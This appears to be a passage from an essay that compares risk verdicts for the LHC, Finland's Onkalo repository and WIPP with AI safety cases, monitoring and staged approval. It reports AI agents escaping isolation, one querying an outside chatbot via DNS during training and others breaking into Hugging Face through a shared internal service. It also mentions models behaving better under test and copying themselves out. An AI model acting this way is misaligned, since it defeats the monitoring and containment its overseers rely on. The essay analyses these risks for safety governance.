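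Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, used white dwarfs and neutron stars to close most of this gap. A white dwarf has roughly the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth, and is dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. Giddings and Mangano calculated how quickly a trapped black hole could grow under worst-case assumptions. The growth rate depends on how many dimensions space-time has. With seven or more, growth is so slow that the Earth would last for billions of years. With five or six, the black holes would grow faster, but they would have destroyed old white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

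The evidence that neutral black holes would be harmless is thinner than the billions of natural equivalents of the LHC programme suggest. *The Black Hole Case* points out that the argument depended on eight white dwarfs. It also notes that a CERN committee called the 2008 review "proof" of safety, and that the review's conclusion went further than Giddings and Mangano's own. That criticism of the wording seems fair. The risk was still extremely small, because a dangerous black hole would have to be stable, neutral and fast-growing, and the first two properties already conflict with well-supported physics.

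A more powerful collider needs a new safety analysis. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeats the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. The cosmic-ray energy needed to match a collider rises with the square of the collider's energy, so the evidence must come from cosmic rays about 50 times as energetic as those that match the LHC, and these are much rarer. The most energetic cosmic rays ever observed match a collider roughly 30 times as powerful as the LHC. Physicists would have no natural record to rely on for a collider more powerful than that.

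### Onkalo and the next million years

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for longer than civilisation has existed, so nobody can test a permanent repository for its full lifetime. Finland's government still granted an operating licence to the world's first such repository on 22 October 2026, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). This is the closest precedent for what the Statement on Superintelligence calls for, because a regulator used conditional projections to formally judge the repository safe.

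The store, called Onkalo, is a set of tunnels 400 to 450 metres down in the bedrock of Olkiluoto island. The waste company Posiva plans to put about 3,300 canisters there, holding up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in total. The American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026) lists the barriers as an iron and copper canister, clay around it, more clay filling the tunnels, and the rock. For anyone at the surface to receive a radiation dose, water would have to seep through the clay, corrode the copper, dissolve some of the fuel and carry it up through the clay and hundreds of metres of rock.

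The barriers don't have to last forever, because radioactive material decays by a simple law:

fraction left = (1/2)<sup>time ÷ half-life</sup>

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years. About 75% of it is left after 10,000 years, under 6% after 100,000 years, and almost none after a million. A canister that holds for 100,000 years therefore removes most of this danger, because most of the plutonium decays inside it. Iodine-129, with a half-life of about 16 million years, hardly decays over the same period, so its safety depends on how slowly it escapes and how much it spreads out on the way.

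Posiva's analysts begin with a scenario in which every barrier works as designed. In other scenarios, a canister leaves the factory with a hidden hole, meltwater from a future ice sheet washes some of the clay away, an earthquake shears a canister, or someone drills into the store by accident. For each scenario, they model corrosion, groundwater and chemistry to calculate how much radioactive material would reach the surface, and when.

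For the first several thousand years, Finnish rules allow the most exposed people to receive at most 0.1 millisieverts a year, about 4% of the average natural dose worldwide. After that, they limit how much of each radioactive substance may leave the rock each year. The switch makes sense because nobody can predict where people will live or what they will eat in 50,000 years, but geologists can make some predictions about the rock. Climate researchers similarly give their models emissions as an input, so the models don't need to predict politics.

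The calculated results are well within these rules. SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, worked with Posiva on a version of the design in which the canisters lie on their sides, and every case they calculated met the Finnish criteria. The cases included a simple scenario in which people drink from a well, which avoids guessing how future people will farm and fish. Posiva (2010) found that releases and doses were nearly the same with upright canisters, and described the radiological effects as negligible.

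A company that wants a licence has an interest in such results, so the review by STUK, Finland's radiation and nuclear safety authority, matters more. When Posiva applied to build the store, STUK accepted that the store would be safe after closure but wanted clearer arguments and less uncertainty about how well the barriers would perform. Posiva got permission to build but had to keep improving its safety case.

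STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, began its final review of the spent fuel repository in May 2022. The ministry originally wanted an answer by the end of 2023, but the review took more than four years. World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* reports that STUK attributed the delay to gaps in the documents and changes to the plant, and had also found uncertainties whose effects on long-term safety still needed analysis. STUK gave a positive verdict on 4 August 2026, after considering safety over at least 100,000 and up to a million years. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) puts the work by STUK and its outside experts since 2000 at more than 250 person-years.

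Even this verdict is provisional. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), Posiva can't put any fuel underground until STUK has inspected the facility, and no start date has been set. Posiva must also submit an updated long-term safety case within ten years. Workers will keep adding canisters until the 2120s and then seal the tunnels. Until then, a future government could have the canisters dug up, at great expense, if it learned something alarming.

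### Natural analogues and their limits

Geologists can partly check the models against ancient natural deposits. About two billion years ago, uranium ore at Oklo in Gabon became concentrated enough to start a nuclear chain reaction, which ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years. The reactions produced plutonium and many of the other substances found in spent fuel. Most of the plutonium and many of the metals stayed within a few metres of where they formed, even though they had no canister around them and there was groundwater in the rock. Iodine, caesium and the gases mostly escaped.

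Oklo is good evidence that rock can hold plutonium for a very long time, but its loss of iodine is a warning that some fission products can escape. It doesn't test Onkalo's copper or clay, and the rock at the two sites is different. Oklo is also a biased sample, because geologists couldn't have found a natural reactor that had leaked away completely.

The copper is the most disputed part of the design. Some Swedish researchers argued that copper can corrode even in water without oxygen, which would shorten the life of the canisters. In 2018 a Swedish court examined plans for a store of the same type and wouldn't support them without better evidence about the canisters, but the Swedish government approved the store in 2022. The canisters are one of several barriers, so an error about them would weaken the safety case without necessarily destroying it.

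The United States combines scenarios differently. Its Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), in a salt bed in New Mexico, has taken radioactive military waste since 1999. Under the plant's safety rule, the chance that releases over 10,000 years exceed a set amount must be less than one in ten, and the chance that they exceed ten times that amount must be less than one in 1,000. Applying the rule therefore requires probabilities for events such as someone drilling into the salt, whereas climate scenario designers refuse to assign probabilities to emissions. Because nobody can prove how the store will perform, the rule requires a "reasonable expectation" that it will meet the limits, rather than proof.

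WIPP still had a serious accident in 2014. A drum burst underground because workers at Los Alamos had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter, which reacted with the waste. Some radioactive material reached the surface, and the site stopped taking waste for almost three years. The models of salt and groundwater may still be right, since the accident came from the packing, which they didn't cover.

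Onkalo and WIPP have all four things needed to turn a projection into a safety judgment, including a full set of scenarios and a limit, although each of the four is open to criticism. People could also respond to a failure, as they could to a missed temperature target. If Onkalo's barriers failed early, some people near Olkiluoto might drink contaminated water, but others could warn them, move them or treat the water.

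### What goes into an AI safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular setting. Its authors split the claim into smaller ones until they have evidence for each. For an AI agent that a company wants to train on isolated computers, the smaller claims might be:

1. The agent can't reach the internet.
2. If it does, a monitor will notice.
3. Staff can then stop it before it does serious harm.

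Tests by hired attackers could support the first claim, planted misbehaviour could test the second, and drills could test the third.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument that an advanced AI system is safe. The first is that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The second is that outside controls would prevent one. The third is that the system is trustworthy, so it wouldn't cause one even though it could. The fourth is that AI advisers judge the system safe and have earned enough trust for people to defer to them. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as systems became more capable.

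An argument from inability was easy to make in 2024, when models struggled to complete long tasks. It has become much harder to make for models related to ones that have broken into real companies' systems. Developers haven't yet reached the third kind of argument, which relies on alignment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞, describes OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that, for research models, it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.

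OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. Research models train without an internet connection. Models that staff use can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so alignment and monitoring become more important. Public release adds outside users who may try to misuse the model, so the company also investigates suspicious accounts.

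An incident on 20 September tested all three claims in the list above. During a training task that involved searching for information, an agent found that it could send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The first claim was therefore false, but the second was true because a monitor noticed within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, but the task kept running for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it, which would be far too long for a more dangerous system.

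OpenAI paused work on its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent blocks. It also has a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is an improvement, but most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order, and the control doesn't help people decide sooner.

OpenAI compares its layers of protection to those in other safety-critical fields, and Onkalo uses the same idea. Like separate safety arguments, layers help most if they don't share a weakness. Onkalo's copper, clay and granite have little in common, and corrosion in one doesn't crack the next. Software layers can share a weakness more easily. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they used a single internal service both to pass messages between agents meant to be isolated and to reach the internet.

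OpenAI doesn't present any of this as a finished safety case. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. STUK didn't have this problem, because the properties of copper and granite stayed the same while it reviewed the documents about them.

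These arguments cover only models that exist or are in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, applies to models it has released and, for some risks, to models it uses internally. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level needs them even during development. Neither document argues that a superintelligence would be safe.

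### Proof from a model of the world

A more ambitious proposal would replace most of the testing with proof. David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, described its three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or at least that the chance of breaking it is below a stated limit.

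For an AI that controls the cooling of a chemical reactor, the world model would be the equations for heat and flow, and the specification might require the temperature to stay below 200 °C. The proof would show that no sequence of commands the AI can send will raise the temperature above that limit.

The main attraction of such a proof is that it covers every action available to the system, including those it would hide from a tester. Recognising a test doesn't help the system if the proof rules out the harmful action in all circumstances. No other method here deals with that problem as directly.

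The obvious weakness of such a proof is that its world model may be incomplete. If the reactor has a cracked pipe that isn't in the equations, the proof remains valid and the reactor may still explode. Castle Bravo's designers made a mistake of this kind when they left out a reaction. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the threats people most want to exclude, such as an engineered pandemic, depend on biology and human behaviour that nobody can model well enough. Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate and groundwater models can't be proven correct because proof is possible only in a closed system, and the same limit applies to these world models.

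Specifications are also hard to write. "Keep the reactor below 200 °C" is easy to specify, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "don't harm people" that would cover a system able to give advice, start companies and design drugs. A system could fully satisfy a poor definition and still cause a disaster.

In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone could write proofs of the necessary size, because computer-checked proofs took experts years. AI agents now write proofs millions of lines long in weeks or less, so this objection is much weaker. Producing the proof may soon be easier than making sure the world model and the specification are accurate.

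Supporters can reply that a world model needn't be exact if its errors exaggerate the danger, as the 1946 scientists' assumptions did. This works when people know which assumptions are cautious. The 1946 scientists knew because more reactions between nitrogen nuclei always meant more heat. For a superintelligence that persuades people or does new science, it's often unclear which assumptions would be cautious. Formal proof therefore seems most promising for AI with a narrow job and few ways to affect the world, and least promising for the systems in the Statement.

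### The cases side by side

| Case | Governing law known | Natural record of harsher conditions | Safety margin | Can proceed in stages | Can adapt to its assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning the atmosphere | Yes, the balance of energy gained and lost | None used | About 1.6, on pessimistic assumptions | Partly, with gradually larger bombs | No |
| LHC | Mostly, with worst-case assumptions for the rest | Yes, cosmic rays | About 100,000 natural LHC programmes on Earth; eight white dwarfs for neutral black holes | Yes, by raising the energy | No |
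| Onkalo | Mostly; decay is well known, corrosion less so | Partly, including Oklo | Calculated releases within the limits, with several barriers | Yes, until the tunnels close | No |
| AI models of 2026 | No | None | No overall figure | Yes, while people can contain them | To some extent |
| Superintelligence | No | None | Unknown | Only until a step that people can't reverse | Probably |

No earlier case scored well in every column. The 1946 scientists had no natural record, but they had a good equation. For neutral black holes, physicists had only speculative theories, so they relied on evidence from old stars. Onkalo has imperfect laws and analogues, and compensates with extra barriers and a slow, reversible process. A strong column can apparently make up for a weak one. For AI, the first two columns are both empty, so nearly everything depends on the safeguards and on proceeding in stages.

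The last column raises a new problem, because an AI system might behave better when it is being tested. Granite behaves the same whether or not STUK is inspecting it, and copper can't try to pass a corrosion test, so the other cases give no guidance on how to assess a system that might try to pass.

### Approval in stages

AI developers could copy Onkalo's slow process, even though AI has no equivalent of its geology. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes a similar approach in which AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

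Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Finland had answered all three questions before it licensed its Onkalo nuclear waste repository. The proposal does include the sensible principle that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

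OpenAI's suggested measure, perplexity, is less convincing. Perplexity is the text-prediction loss in another form, and GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss although o3 was far more capable. A limit based on loss could have allowed that whole increase in capability without a review, so it would need to be combined with direct tests of what models can do.

Small steps leave fewer unknowns for each verdict, and people can also go back a step if something goes wrong. The risk at each step is roughly:

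risk = chance that the step is dangerous × chance that people fail to notice and reverse it in time

Suppose each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous system. If nobody could reverse such a mistake, the total risk would be about 18%. If people caught and reversed 95% of these mistakes, the risk would be 0.05% per step and about 1% in total.

Suppose that people can reverse the first 19 steps but not the last. The total risk rises to about 1.9%, and the last step alone accounts for more than half of it. Approval for that step has to meet nearly the full standard of a single safety verdict, because no later review can correct a mistake. The earlier steps would provide evidence, but according to the before-and-after argument, all of it would come from systems that couldn't have taken control.

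At Onkalo, everyone knows that sealing the tunnels, a century from now, will be hard to reverse, and STUK's successors can prepare for it. AI developers may not recognise a hard-to-reverse step in advance. Publishing a model's weights is clearly irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies. So is a theft of the weights, which the company may not notice. If a system copied itself to outside computers, that would also be hard to undo, and it might happen before anyone had approved the system's release.

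The most important safety check should come before release. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation, and the September incident happened during training. The Critical level in OpenAI's framework is better designed in this respect because it requires safeguards during development. But a company has to build a model before it can test whether the model has reached that level. To be safe, a review would have to come before training and rely on a prediction of what the training will produce.

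Time is another difficulty. STUK could spend four years on a review because the fuel was safe in interim storage and no competitor could overtake Posiva by burying waste faster. OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, and the company says it came "at a real competitive cost". An AI model would be obsolete by the end of a four-year review. Reviews of smaller steps could be faster, but they would still need enough time for problems to appear, and some problems may appear only after months of use.

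Reviewers could still approve much of a system's development in stages instead of giving a single verdict. They could refuse any step unless the system runs on computers that people control, monitors have caught planted misbehaviour at a known rate, and someone has shown that the off switch works. The rule would have to apply to every company that could build such a system, because a company that skipped a stage could take the irreversible step for everyone.
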